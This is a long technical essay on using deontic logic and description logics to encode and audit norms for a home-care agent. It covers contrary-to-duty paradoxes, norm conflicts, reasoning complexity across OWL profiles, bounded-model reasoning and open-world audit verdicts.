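Conditions outside the operator cause trouble of their own, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But standard deontic logic derives a contradiction:

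1. O(go) (premise)
2. O(go → tell) (premise)
3. ¬go → O(¬tell) (premise)
4. ¬go (premise)
5. O(go) → O(tell) (from 2, by axiom K)
6. O(tell) (from 1 and 5)
7. O(¬tell) (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O(¬tell) (from 6, by axiom D), which contradicts line 7

An obvious repair is to give the conditionals in lines 2 and 3 the same form. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬go → ¬tell) removes the contradiction, but the new line already follows from O(go). Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if he doesn't go" is true there. O(¬go → tell) is true for the same reason, so neither formula determines what Jones should do once he has stayed at home. Rewriting line 2 as go → O(tell) fails in a similar way, because it follows simply from Jones not going.

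Dropping axiom D doesn't help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* notes that O(tell) and O(¬tell) would both remain, and that in any similar logic such a pair makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

Chisholm's line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is a duty that arises when someone has broken another duty. The home-care agent needs such duties too. Suppose that it has texted Anna without consent, and that its builders have given it these rules:

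- O(¬text): it ought not to send an unconsented text.
- O(¬text → ¬notice): it ought to be that if it sends no such text, it sends Maria no breach notice, since a false one would worry her.
- text → O(notice): if it sends such a text, it ought to send Maria a breach notice.

Together with the fact that the agent sent the text, these rules have the same form as Chisholm's. The logic implies both that the agent ought to send the notice and that it ought not to. Builders can hardly leave such rules out, because the duty to report an incident or make a correction arises only after something has gone wrong. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, consider this kind of reasoning essential for systems of interacting agents. They call "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because researchers no longer treat that logic as the standard.

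A system can avoid the contradiction and still produce a duty that no sensible rule-writer would want. Many proposals combine the duty not to text with the duty to send a notice, so the agent ought both to refrain from sending the text and to notify Maria that it sent the text. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

### Making the condition part of the obligation

Logicians now almost universally agree that O and the ordinary "if" cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations. Dyadic deontic logic builds the condition into the operator, so O(q | p) means "given p, it ought to be that q". Bengt Hansson's 1969 semantics ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q | p) is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional duty Oq means that q is true in the best worlds overall.

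The builders of the home-care agent might rank the possibilities like this, best first:

1. No text and no notice
2. No text, but a false notice
3. A text and a notice
4. A text and no notice

The best world overall has no text and no notice, so O(¬text) and O(¬notice | ¬text) are both true. Among the worlds with a text, the best has a notice, so O(notice | text) is also true. Learning that the agent sent the text doesn't change the ranking of worlds, so no contradiction arises.

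Hansson's semantics produces no instruction to send the notice. The agent sent the text, and given the text it ought to send a notice, but the reasoner cannot conclude O(notice). O(notice) is false because the best world has no notice. The semantics gives up factual detachment, the inference from p and O(q | p) to Oq, but keeps deontic detachment, the inference from Op and O(q | p) to Oq. A theory that accepts both without limit brings back Chisholm's conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

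Unlimited factual detachment has its own problem, which James Forrester illustrated in 1984. Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently, and that he is going to kill her. Factual detachment then implies that he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone.

A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. This suits the home-care agent. Once the text has gone out, the agent can't take it back, and it ought to notify Maria. While the text is still a draft, the agent's duty is not to send it. But to apply the compromise, an engineer needs a language that can express what is settled at a given moment, and neither O nor a ranking of worlds can express that.

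In 2002, José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a system with separate operators for ideal and actual duties, in which an agent's decision can be enough to make a condition count as settled. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape. Someone who decides to break a promise gets an actual duty to apologise, while keeping the promise becomes only an ideal duty, even though they could still change their mind. A home-care agent using this system could schedule a text message without the required consent, then start preparing the breach notice when it should be cancelling the message.

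### Withdrawing conclusions

The defeasible reply changes what "if" means. It uses a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can remove an old conclusion, unlike in the logics discussed so far. Daniel Bonevac suggested in 1998 that "if p then q" should mean that q is true in all the normal worlds where p is true. A reasoner may then infer q from p unless it has information to the contrary.

Under this reading, the home-care rules alone imply that the agent ought not to send a breach notice. When the reasoner is given the information about the text, it withdraws that conclusion and infers that the agent ought to send one. This gives the agent a definite instruction, which Hansson's semantics could not do.

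But Bonevac's approach has trouble distinguishing a violated duty from a cancelled one. In the Internet Encyclopedia's version of the example, someone who breaks a promise and apologises intuitively violates a derived duty not to apologise, but in Bonevac's system that duty no longer follows from the premises. The original duty to keep the promise remains, so an auditor of the home-care agent would still find the text sent without consent. For derived duties, though, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent broke a duty or the duty never applied.

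This matters most for exceptions. After a fall, the agent may call emergency support without consent. Doing so breaks no norm, so the agent doesn't have to send Maria a breach notice, which it would have to do after texting Anna without consent. SLEEC's "unless" clauses describe cases like the emergency call, where the normal response no longer applies.

### Priorities and real conflicts

An engineer can write every exception into the norm it limits, as the description logic version does for emergency calls, but this becomes unwieldy as norms multiply. The alternative is to rank the norms. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a person who has promised to meet someone for lunch but whose child starts choking. The duty to rush the child to hospital overrides the promise. Similarly, if the fall norm ranks above the consent norm, the home-care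 agent should call emergency support even when Maria refuses. If her refusal should take priority, the builders can reverse the ranking without changing either norm.

The operator O lets an engineer describe a broken duty but not a conflict between duties, which standard deontic logic treats as a contradiction. In another example from the same entry, a person has promised one friend to be at a meeting and another friend to stay away from it. People do make such promises, and neither duty clearly outranks the other. The home-care norms without an exception, written as fallen → O(call) and ¬consent → O(¬call), also contradict axiom D as soon as Maria falls and refuses, before the agent has done anything.

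Removing axiom D makes the conflict expressible, but then it spreads to everything else. Here is how a dispute about a phone call leads to a duty to switch off the heating:

1. O(call) (from the fall norm)
2. O(¬call) (from the consent norm)
3. O(call or heating off) (from 1, because "call" entails "call or heating off")
4. O(heating off) (from 2 and 3, because not calling leaves only the other option)

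A checker that reasons like this is useless in the cases where people need it. It should report that the two norms conflict when Maria falls and refuses, name the norms and facts involved, and still draw sound conclusions about the heating. A person has to see the report, because logic can't determine whether Maria's safety outweighs her refusal. If the software applied one norm without reporting the conflict, it would be making that decision for her.

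Logicians stop the spread by restricting one of the steps. Van der Torre and Tan divide derivations into two phases. A reasoner must combine duties before weakening them, so it can't weaken O(call) in line 3 and then combine the result with O(¬call). Another option is to give up aggregation, the rule that infers O(p and q) from Op and Oq. Dropping it everywhere, however, would also block harmless inferences, such as the one from a duty to call and a duty to unlock the door to a duty to do both. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, propose a logic that applies aggregation as far as possible. If the duties are consistent, it gives the same results as standard deontic logic. This is useful for a checker because the engineer doesn't have to know in advance whether the norms conflict.

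### What "permitted" can mean

Standard deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional. But real rulebooks have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing someone's search data before any law dealt with the practice. Similarly, the home-care norms don't specify whether the agent may photograph visitors. The logic implies that photographing them is either forbidden or permitted, but the norms entail neither. An engineer who concludes that it is allowed has added a rule that everything unmentioned is permitted.

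One solution is to add an operator that means "according to this set of norms". An engineer can then state that the norms do not classify photographing visitors as obligatory, optional or forbidden, without denying that it must be one of the three.

Broersen and colleagues list several stronger kinds of permission:

- An explicit permission is one that somebody has actually granted, for example that the agent may text the doctor about appointments.
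- A permission can be an exception to an existing obligation, such as the permission to call emergency support without consent after a fall.
- A dynamic permission limits what people may forbid in future, like a constitutional right. Maria might have a right to have the agent call her lawyer, whatever rules her family adds later.

The differences show up when the rules change. Suppose the family bans all texts after 9 p.m. If texting the doctor was permitted only because no rule forbade it, the ban adds a rule where there was none. If somebody had explicitly permitted it at any hour, the ban conflicts with that permission, and a checker should report the conflict.

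Permissions that contain "or" are hard to formalize. "The agent may text Anna or the doctor" normally means that it may text either of them, but standard deontic logic doesn't allow this inference. Adding the inference as a general principle would make permission to do one thing imply permission to do anything. For example, if the agent may text Anna, then it may also "text Anna or empty Maria's bank account", since texting Anna is one way to do that. The new principle would then permit emptying the account. It's safer to write separate permissions for texting Anna and texting the doctor.

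The word "ought" is also hard to translate, because it is weaker than "must" in ordinary English. A care guideline might read "the agent ought to offer Maria a call to her daughter, but it may skip this". If an engineer translates "ought" as the obligation operator O and "may" as "not forbidden", the result is a contradiction, because it makes the offer both obligatory and not obligatory. The engineer has to separate requirements from recommendations before translating either.

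### Norms as pairs of conditions

Another way to keep violations expressible is to represent a norm as an ordered pair instead of a statement about what happens, as Odelstad and Boman (2003) do in *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation*. The first element, the ground, is a descriptive condition. The second, the consequence, describes what an agent must or may do. The conditions of each kind form a Boolean algebra, so "and", "or" and "not" work as usual, and the norms link the two algebras. If the ground is true of particular agents, the consequence applies to them. An agent that then acts contrary to the consequence has broken the norm, but its action doesn't contradict the pair.

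One example is a team of robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares around it. Under one norm, if two robots' areas overlap by six squares, a robot that moves must leave an overlap of at least four. Another norm forbids a move that makes all nine squares overlap.

The consequences use an action operator, Do(x, q), meaning that agent x sees to it that q. This can expose ambiguities in ordinary prohibitions. Let q be "Anna learns of the fall". The agent can see to it that she learns, see to it that she doesn't, or remain passive. Each of these may be permitted or not, and at least one must be, which leaves seven possible combinations. "The agent must not tell Anna" excludes only the option of seeing to it that she learns. Three combinations remain:

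- The agent may stay passive or actively keep the news from her.
- The agent must stay passive.
- The agent must actively keep the news from her, perhaps by stopping a neighbour from calling.

Maria presumably doesn't want the last of these, and a formal norm can exclude it.

The pairs don't solve every problem. Odelstad and Boman adopt rules for "shall" that include axiom D, so two norms with opposite consequences still produce a contradiction when both grounds are true. In the example, each robot chooses its preferred act from the permitted ones, and none of the eight norms covers a robot that has already broken one.

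### Linking norms to violations and sanctions

Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation in terms of its violation. He defined Op ("p is obligatory") as □(¬p → s), where s means "a sanction is due", so the formula reads "necessarily, if p is false, a sanction is due". A further axiom is that s is not necessary, so it is possible to avoid every violation. The "Prohibited" class in the description logic version of the consent norm is similar to s but applies to individual actions. The word "sanction" is somewhat misleading, because there may be duties that nobody has a right to punish people for breaking. An engineer can read s as "somebody has broken a norm".

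Anderson's definition makes violations explicit, but every theorem of standard deontic logic still follows from it, so Chisholm's four premises remain contradictory if an engineer writes them the same way. A single s also records only that something has gone wrong, not what it was or how often it happened.

In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. They explain that earlier researchers had numbered violations by norm, which handled some contrary-to-duty cases but couldn't represent a second violation of the same norm. Another earlier system couldn't handle repeated duties such as paying rent. Mellema and Dignum's logic also records repairs and punishments, so that one norm can take effect when an agent violates another. In their example, dropping litter in a plaza violates one norm and activates a second,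 which gives the person a deadline for picking the litter up and imposes a fine if they miss it.

The home-care agent's breach notice fits this pattern. If the agent texts Anna without consent, it violates the consent norm and must notify Maria within, say, an hour. If it misses that deadline, it loses access to its contact list until a technician inspects the agent. Each text sent without consent is a separate violation, and notifying Maria about one doesn't repair another.

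Mellema and Dignum designed their logic for social simulations, where software controls the whole world and the history of each run is certain. In a real home, the agent's log may not record whether Maria consented, in which case a checker can't determine whether there was a violation to repair.

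## What does a more expressive language cost?

The consent norm uses "and", "some" and "not". A reasoner can handle "and" and "some" in polynomial time. Adding "not" makes the worst case exponential, and other features increase it further. An engineer therefore has to decide which norms are worth the extra reasoning time.

For years, researchers doubted that a useful description logic could allow reasoning in polynomial time. *Pushing the EL Envelope* (Baader, Brandt and Lutz, 2005) traces this doubt to an early decision to treat "only" (∀r.C) as indispensable. Reasoning in a logic with just "and" and "only" is EXPTIME-complete if the logic allows general axioms of the form C ⊑ D. From the mid-1990s, most researchers stopped looking for tractable logics and worked on making expressive ones fast in practice. But reasoning in EL, a small logic that has "some" in place of "only", turned out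 to take polynomial time even with such axioms.

The table below compares the worst-case complexity of six logics for deciding whether a class can have members or whether one class subsumes another, with the norms counted as part of the input. The DL-Lite result comes from *The DL-Lite Family and Relations* (Artale, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014), the next three from Baader and colleagues, and the last two from Kazakov's *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ*. NLOGSPACE is a complexity class inside PTIME whose problems need very little memory.

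| Language | Main features | Worst case | A norm or rule it can state | One it cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL-Lite (core) | "Has some r-link", inverse relations, disjoint classes | NLOGSPACE-complete | No obligatory action is prohibited | A contact marked "unconsented" that reaches an outsider is prohibited |
| EL | "And", "some" | PTIME | A contact marked "unconsented" that reaches an outsider is prohibited | No obligatory action is prohibited |
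| EL++ | EL plus ⊥, nominals, relation chains, limited use of numbers | PTIME | Both of the above | A contact with an outsider that does not have a user's consent is prohibited |
| ALC | "And", "or", "not", "some", "only" | EXPTIME-complete | The consent norm in full | A message to more than two outsiders is prohibited |
| SHOIQ | ALC plus counting, inverse relations, nominals, transitive relations | NEXPTIME-complete | A message to more than two outsiders is prohibited | Anyone to whom a target forwards messages is also a target |
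| SROIQ | SHOIQ plus restricted relation chains | N2EXPTIME-complete | Anyone to whom a target forwards messages is also a target | The two-outsider limit, counting people reached by forwarding |

The rows aren't a strict ladder. EL++ has relation chains, for example, and ALC doesn't.

### The consent norm without "not"

An engineer can move the negated part of the consent norm to the other side of the axiom without changing its models:

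Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊑ Prohibited ⊔ ∃consentedBy.User

Every contact with an outsider is now either prohibited or has a user's consent. A "not" on the left therefore does the same work as an "or" on the right, and EL has neither. The closest EL version needs a new class:

UnconsentedContact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊑ Prohibited

The reasoner can't infer from this axiom which contacts are unconsented, so a person or the agent's logging software has to assert text1 : UnconsentedContact. If neither does, the reasoner won't classify the text as prohibited, even if it's clear to a human reader that Maria never agreed.

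EL++ can at least add two safeguards:

- Obligatory ⊓ Prohibited ⊑ ⊥
- UnconsentedContact ⊓ ∃consentedBy.User ⊑ ⊥

The second of these makes a log inconsistent if it marks a text as unconsented and also records consent for it. It does not catch the opposite mistake, a contact with neither a mark nor a consent record. Catching that would take an axiom that every contact has one or the other, which again requires an "or".

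The cheaper version still exposes the conflict between the consent norm and the fall norm. Suppose the engineer makes UnconsentedFallResponse a subclass of both FallResponse and UnconsentedContact. The EL++ algorithm keeps a list for each class of the classes that must contain it. Each list starts with the class itself and ⊤, and the algorithm only ever adds to it. For UnconsentedFallResponse it proceeds as follows:

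1. Add FallResponse and UnconsentedContact, from the two subclass axioms.
2. Add Obligatory, because every fall response is obligatory.
3. Record a target link to Outsider, because every fall response reaches an outsider.
4. Add Prohibited, because the list has UnconsentedContact and there is a target link to Outsider.
5. Add ⊥, because the list has both Obligatory and Prohibited. The class can't have members.

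The ALC proof had to try four options for the same norm, but this one has no options to try. The algorithm also uses a single representative for Outsider, however many classes need an outsider as a target. With 1,000 class names, the lists can hold about a million entries in total. The links for each relation have a similar limit, so the algorithm classifies the whole ontology in a polynomial number of steps.

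The EL++ version no longer entails the suspicious conclusion that every fall response has consent, so the engineer finds the conflict only by defining the impossible class.

### "Or" and its disguises

Disjunction adds computation because the reasoner has to consider separate cases. Suppose the home-care agent sent three texts to outsiders, one after another. Maria refused text1 and agreed to text3, and the log has no record of consent for text2. An auditor asks whether the agent ever sent a prohibited text immediately before one with consent.

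With the full consent norm, the answer is yes. If text2 is prohibited, then text2 and text3 are such a pair. If it isn't, then Maria consented to it, and text1 and text2 are such a pair. Neither pair is certain, so the reasoner must examine both cases. With 30 unrecorded texts, there are more than a billion combinations of cases. An EL reasoner doesn't split into cases, so it misses the answer when text2 has no recorded mark or consent.

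Baader and colleagues prove that adding "or" to EL makes subsumption EXPTIME-complete, even if the ontology contains only one axiom with an "or", of the form A ⊑ B₁ ⊔ B₂. One is enough because it applies to every member of A, and the reasoner may have to introduce very many of them.

An engineer can also introduce a case split without writing "or". If every fall alert has a primary recipient and a backup recipient, then either one person is both or the alert has at least two recipients. If the language can express "at least two", the reasoner has two cases to consider for each alert. Baader and colleagues use this construction to show that EL with "at least two" is EXPTIME-complete.

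Numeric constraints can also make reasoning harder, which is a problem for norms with deadlines. EL++ can describe calls delayed by more than four minutes, or by exactly four. Adding a description of calls delayed by at most four minutes makes reasoning EXPTIME-hard, because every delay then fits either the "more than" or the "at most" description. An ontology with polynomial-time reasoning can therefore define a class of late calls, but not also a class of punctual calls using the same threshold.

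Removing disjunction ("or") from an expressive logic makes reasoning easier, but the worst case is still exponential. *Worst-Case Optimal Reasoning for the Horn-DL Fragments of OWL 1 and 2* studies versions of SHOIQ and SROIQ without disjunction. The complexity falls from NEXPTIME to EXPTIME for SHOIQ, and from N2EXPTIME to 2EXPTIME for SROIQ. Something other than disjunction must cause the exponentials that remain.

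### Forcing very long chains

One cause is the combination of "some" with "only". "Some" can make the reasoner introduce a new individual, and "only" can dictate what that individual is like. Kazakov describes a well-known technique that uses the two to build a counter. In a home-care version, the agent retries failed calls, and the relation nextAttempt links each attempt to the next. Classes B₁ to Bₙ act as the binary digits of the attempt's number. This axiom flips the lowest digit at every step:

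⊤ ≡ (B₁ ⊓ ∀nextAttempt.¬B₁) ⊔ (¬B₁ ⊓ ∀nextAttempt.B₁)

Similar axioms flip each higher digit when the one below it changes from 1 to 0. Another axiom requires each attempt to have a next attempt unless all its digits are 1. With 20 digits, the engineer writes 23 axioms, and any model with an attempt numbered zero must contain a chain of 1,048,576 attempts. Blocking, which lets a tableau algorithm stop when a chain repeats itself, doesn't help because no two attempts have the same digits.

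Relation chains add a second exponential. Consider these axioms:

- v₀ ∘ v₀ ⊑ v₁
- v₁ ∘ v₁ ⊑ v₂
- and so on up to vₙ

Two v₀ steps make a v₁ step, two v₁ steps make a v₂ step, and a vₙ step covers 2ⁿ of the original steps. Kazakov uses vₙ steps to line up the digits of binary numbers that are 2ⁿ digits long. For n = 5, the numbers have 32 digits, and the counter runs through more than four billion values. The construction uses no counting features, nominals or inverse relations, so a fragment of SROIQ that lacks all three is still 2EXPTIME-hard.

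Description logics easily become undecidable if chains are unrestricted. SROIQ avoids this by requiring an order on the relations. Apart from a few special cases such as transitivity, a chain may only produce a relation from relations earlier in the order, or extend a relation at one end. The forwarding axiom from the home-care ontology, target ∘ forwardsTo ⊑ target, is allowed because it extends target only at the right-hand end. SROIQ forbids an axiom such as r ∘ v ∘ r ⊑ v because it extends v at both ends.

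EL++ is an exception, since it allows chains without this restriction and remains polynomial, but a small addition can change that. Baader, Brandt and Lutz, in *Pushing the EL Envelope Further*, add range restrictions, a limited form of "only" with which an engineer can state, for instance, that every target is a Recipient. If the ontology also has the forwarding axiom, they require the engineer to declare that everyone to whom somebody forwards a message is a Recipient too. Without this requirement, subsumption is undecidable for chains in general, and PSPACE-hard even when all the chains have the same simple form as the forwarding axiom.

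Combining features can also make reasoning much harder, even when each adds little difficulty alone. A DL-Lite ontology can state that every call target is a target, or that each contact has at most one target. Artale and colleagues show that adding either type of statement alone leaves the core logic's complexity unchanged, provided that different names refer to different individuals. Allowing both without restriction makes the logic EXPTIME-complete.

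### Fixed norms and a growing log

The figures so far are for combined complexity, where the input includes both the norms and the data. In data complexity, the norms and the question are fixed, and only the data counts as input. Artale and colleagues recommend combined complexity for designing and testing an ontology, and data complexity when the data is much larger than the ontology. The builders of the home-care agent need both. Before release, they repeatedly change the norms and check them against little or no data. After release, the norms stay much the same while the log grows every day.

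In the computationally easier versions of DL-Lite, answering a question about the data is about as hard as running an ordinary database query. The reasoner uses the ontology to rewrite the question as a query, which the database then runs. If an auditor wants every text marked "unconsented" that has an outsider as a target, and the ontology classes daughters and neighbours as outsiders, the rewritten query returns marked texts whose target is in the Outsider, Daughter or Neighbour table. The rewriting doesn't depend on the log, so the auditor can reuse the query when the log changes.

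Writing the norm as a query also gets around one of DL-Lite's limits, because a query can combine "marked as unconsented" and "reaches an outsider", which the core logic doesn't allow on the left-hand side of an axiom. But the norm is then a query that somebody has to run and not part of the ontology, so a reasoner can't use it to derive further conclusions or compare it with other norms.

For EL, the data complexity of such queries is polynomial. For ALC it is coNP-complete, because of case splits like the one for the three texts. For full OWL 2 DL, Gaggl, Rudolph and Schweizer noted in 2016 that nobody knew whether query answering was decidable (*Fixed-Domain Reasoning for Description Logics*). The low figures for EL and DL-Lite apply when any list in the data may be incomplete. If an engineer declares some lists complete, queries can become coNP-hard even in these two logics (Lutz, Seylan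 and Wolter, 2018, *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*).

### The OWL 2 profiles

OWL 2 has three standard sublanguages, called profiles, which give up some features in exchange for faster reasoning.

OWL 2 EL is based on EL. *Consequence-based Reasoning for Lightweight Description Logics* (Klinov and Parsia, 2013) cites the official description, which recommends OWL 2 EL for ontologies with very large numbers of classes or relations. Several medical ontologies are this large, including SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical terms. A builder who wants the home-care agent to use such a catalogue, say to define which injuries count as an emergency, would probably start with OWL 2 EL. The flagged version of the consent norm can be written in it.

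OWL 2 QL is based on DL-Lite and is meant for applications that mainly answer queries over very large amounts of data. It suits a company that wants to use its existing database to audit the logs of thousands of home-care agents.

OWL 2 RL is for rule engines, which derive new facts about the individuals in the data. It doesn't allow "some" on the right-hand side of an axiom, so the engine never has to introduce an individual that isn't already named. The flagged consent norm fits because its "some" is on the left. The axiom that every fall response reaches some outsider has its "some" on the right, so it isn't allowed, and the log would have to include a named outsider for each response.

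None of the profiles can express the original consent norm, which has a "not" on its left side. An engineer who needs that norm has to use full OWL 2 DL and accept its higher worst-case complexity.

That may be acceptable. Krötzsch (2011) explained on a web standards mailing list that SROIQ's second exponential comes from relation chains and tends to be small in practice, because complex chains are rare in real ontologies. Khan and Porres checked software designs with up to 2,000 elements in seconds using full OWL 2 reasoners. Better algorithms also help. Klinov and Parsia report that in 2009 Kazakov classified all of GALEN, a large medical ontology, in a few seconds with a method that derived the subsumptions that hold without testing those that don't. These measurements are old and none involves norms for an agent, so a builder should time the reasoner on the actual rule set.

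### Reasoning about a fixed list of individuals

Another way to reduce the computation needed is to keep the expressive language but limit the situations the reasoner considers. In standard description logic, a model can have any number of individuals, even infinitely many. *Bound Your Models! How to Make OWL an ASP Modeling Language* (Gaggl, Rudolph and Schweizer, 2015) considers only models whose individuals are exactly those the ontology names. Gaggl and colleagues found that many practitioners already assumed OWL worked this way.

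Under this bounded-model semantics, checking the consistency of a SROIQ ontology is NP-complete instead of N2EXPTIME-complete. A program can guess a situation by choosing which individuals belong to each class and which pairs each relation links. It can then check each axiom against the guess in polynomial time. It never has to build a chain of a million call attempts, because a situation contains no more attempts than are named in the ontology.

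Finding the right guess can still be hard. With five individuals, four classes and two relations, there are 20 yes-or-no questions about classes and 50 about relations, so there are 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) possible situations. Some of the answers are in the recorded facts, and a good solver rules out most of the remaining situations without listing them.

Gaggl and colleagues leave this search to answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which each solution is a set of facts that satisfies the rules. Their translation has a part that generates candidate situations and a part that rejects those that violate an axiom. For the consent norm, it would look roughly like this:

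```
prohibited(X)  :- thing(X), not -prohibited(X).
-prohibited(X) :- thing(X), not prohibited(X).

:- contact(X), target(X,Y), outsider(Y),
   #count{Z : consentedBy(X,Z), user(Z)} < 1,
   not prohibited(X).
```

The first two rules make every individual either prohibited or not prohibited. Other classes and relations have similar pairs of rules. The last rule rejects any situation in which a contact reaches an outsider, no user has consented to it, and it isn't prohibited. The situations that satisfy all the rules are the bounded models of the ontology.

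An ASP solver can also list these models, which standard description logic reasoners don't do. An engineer could ask for every situation in which the home-care agent responds to a fall and Maria hasn't consented, then read through them. To test this, Gaggl and colleagues described the rules of Sudoku in an ontology with 108 named individuals. Their tool, Wolpertinger, solved a puzzle in about 6 seconds and generated a million filled grids in under 5 minutes. They asked HermiT, an ordinary OWL reasoner, only whether the ontology was consistent, and it gave no answer within 15 minutes.

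HermiT can be used in such a test because OWL can express the restriction. The engineer adds one axiom saying that everything is one of the named individuals, and others saying that those individuals are all different. But the first axiom is a huge "or", which ordinary reasoners aren't optimised for. In another test, the ontology required a chain with one more individual than was available. HermiT took 2.3 seconds to detect the contradiction with 8 individuals and 144 seconds with 10. With 11, the researchers stopped it after 15 minutes. Wolpertinger's time also grew steeply, reaching 85 seconds with 11.

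A fixed list makes consistency harder to check in the logics where it is normally easiest. Suppose Maria's answering machine has messages from unidentified callers, each of whom must be one of her three children, and some pairs of messages are clearly in different voices. Deciding whether the callers can be matched to the children is the same problem as deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours, which is NP-complete. In their later paper, Gaggl and colleagues use this correspondence to show that checking consistency over a fixed list is NP-hard even for a logic that can state only facts and the disjointness of classes. The check is therefore NP-complete for every language from that one up to SROIQ, including DL-Lite.

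The complexity falls because the number of individuals is known. Knowing only that the number is finite doesn't help, since SROIQ remains N2EXPTIME-complete over finite models. *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics Extended Version* (2026) lets an engineer declare particular parts of a model finite, and query answering in the logic it studies stays in 2EXPTIME, the same complexity class as before. Even when the number is known, reasoning can be hard if the number is large. Rudolph and Schweizer, in *Not too Big, Not too Small*, show that the NP result depends on counting the list's length as part of the input. If the engineer instead writes a number such as one million in binary, some of these problems rise to NEXPTIME.

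A fixed list suits the home-care agent when its builders know everyone it can contact, for example if the phone dials only the numbers in its address book. It's a poor fit if the agent can call a switchboard that passes messages to unknown people. The list also has to include actions, because the ontology treats each call and text as an individual. To check a design before any calls exist, the engineer has to supply placeholder calls, and the check will miss a conflict that needs three calls if the engineer supplies only two.

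A list that is too short can also produce strange conclusions. An abstract example from Gaggl and colleagues can be applied to a home with two residents, Maria and Jan. Everyone must have an emergency contact, nobody may be the contact for more than one person, and Maria's contact can't be Jan. If the list contains only Maria and Jan, the reasoner concludes that each is their own emergency contact. It no longer draws that conclusion if Anna is added to the list.

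Every bounded model is also a model in the standard sense, so if the solver finds a situation in which the agent breaks the consent norm, the ontology allows that situation and the builders have a fault to fix. If it finds none, they know only that the agent keeps the norm with the listed people and calls. Listing people doesn't settle every fact about them. If the log doesn't record whether Maria consented to text1, she did in some bounded models and didn't in others.

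## What can a reasoner not conclude under the open-world assumption?

Suppose that the home-care agent texts Maria's daughter Anna, and that its log contains three facts about the text but nothing about consent:

- text2 : Contact
- (text2, anna) : target
- anna : Outsider

A description logic reasoner doesn't conclude from the missing entry that Maria didn't consent, or that the agent broke the consent norm. It works under the open-world assumption, which means that a statement missing from the data may be true or false. Databases usually work under the closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false. If an airline's booking table has no row for a passenger, the gate staff conclude that the passenger has no booking.

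The choice between the open-world and closed-world assumptions matters for the consent norm because the norm depends partly on the absence of consent. Logs usually record events well, but few contain an entry for each consent a user did not give.

### Three verdicts

A statement doesn't follow from an ontology if it is false in at least one model. The consent norm and the three facts have these two models, among others:

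- Nobody consented to text2, and text2 is in the class Prohibited.
- Maria is a user who consented to text2, and Prohibited is empty.

Because text2 is prohibited in the first model but not in the second, the reasoner can conclude neither text2 : Prohibited nor text2 : ¬Prohibited. It can conclude only that text2 is prohibited or has a user's consent.

The log does contain Maria's consent for another text to Anna, text3, but the reasoner still can't conclude text3 : ¬Prohibited. The norm written with ⊑ gives only a sufficient condition for an action to be prohibited, so text3 could be prohibited for another reason.

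If the ontology is consistent, an audit of a single action therefore has three possible outcomes:

- Violation: the action is in Prohibited in every model.
- Compliance: the action is outside Prohibited in every model.
- Undetermined: the action is in Prohibited in some models and outside it in others.

To tell these apart, the auditing software has to query the reasoner twice about each action, once to check whether the ontology entails that the action is prohibited and once to check whether it entails that the action is not prohibited. Software that runs only the first query and treats every "no" as compliance would report text2 as compliant.

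The table shows the verdicts for three texts to Anna. In the first case, the log records that no user consented. In the third column, ≡ replaces ⊑ in the norm, which makes the consent norm the agent's only prohibition. In the last column, the consent records are also treated as complete.

| What the log contains | Norm with ⊑ | Norm with ≡ | Norm with ≡, complete consent records |
|---|---|---|---|
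| Maria's refusal (text1) | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Nothing about consent (text2) | Undetermined | Undetermined | Violation |
| Maria's consent (text3) | Undetermined | Compliance | Compliance |

Even with complete consent records, the reasoner can't certify every message. Suppose the agent texts a reminder to Maria herself, and the ontology states that she isn't an outsider. The reminder needs no consent, so the log has no consent entry for it. But the log might omit a second recipient, so the reasoner can't rule out that the reminder reached an outsider. The reasoner could certify the reminder only if the engineer also declared the list of recipients complete.

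### A consent that nobody gave

An "undetermined" verdict at least warns the auditor that information is missing. The fall norm can lead to something worse, because the reasoner may fill the gap with a consent of its own. The home-care ontology states that every fall response is obligatory and is a contact with an outsider, and that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited. Together with the original consent norm, without the exception for emergency calls, this gives the following derivation:

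1. FallResponse ⊑ Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider (given)
2. Contact ⊓ ∃target.Outsider ⊑ Prohibited ⊔ ∃consentedBy.User (the consent norm, rearranged)
3. FallResponse ⊑ Prohibited ⊔ ∃consentedBy.User (from 1 and 2)
4. FallResponse ⊑ ¬Prohibited (every fall response is obligatory, and nothing obligatory is prohibited)
5. FallResponse ⊑ ∃consentedBy.User (from 3 and 4)

Suppose Maria falls and loses consciousness, and the agent calls emergency support. The log records the call as call8 : FallResponse and has no entry for consent. An auditor then puts four questions to the reasoner:

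- Is the ontology consistent? Yes.
- Does the ontology entail that call8 was not prohibited? Yes.
- Did a user consent to call8? Yes.
- Which user? The reasoner returns an empty list.

The first three answers look like an audit that found no violations. Only the fourth gives a hint that the reasoner inferred the consent from the norms and that nobody recorded it. Adding information can remove this hint. If the ontology also states that Maria is the only user, the reasoner concludes that Maria consented to call8, although she was unconscious.

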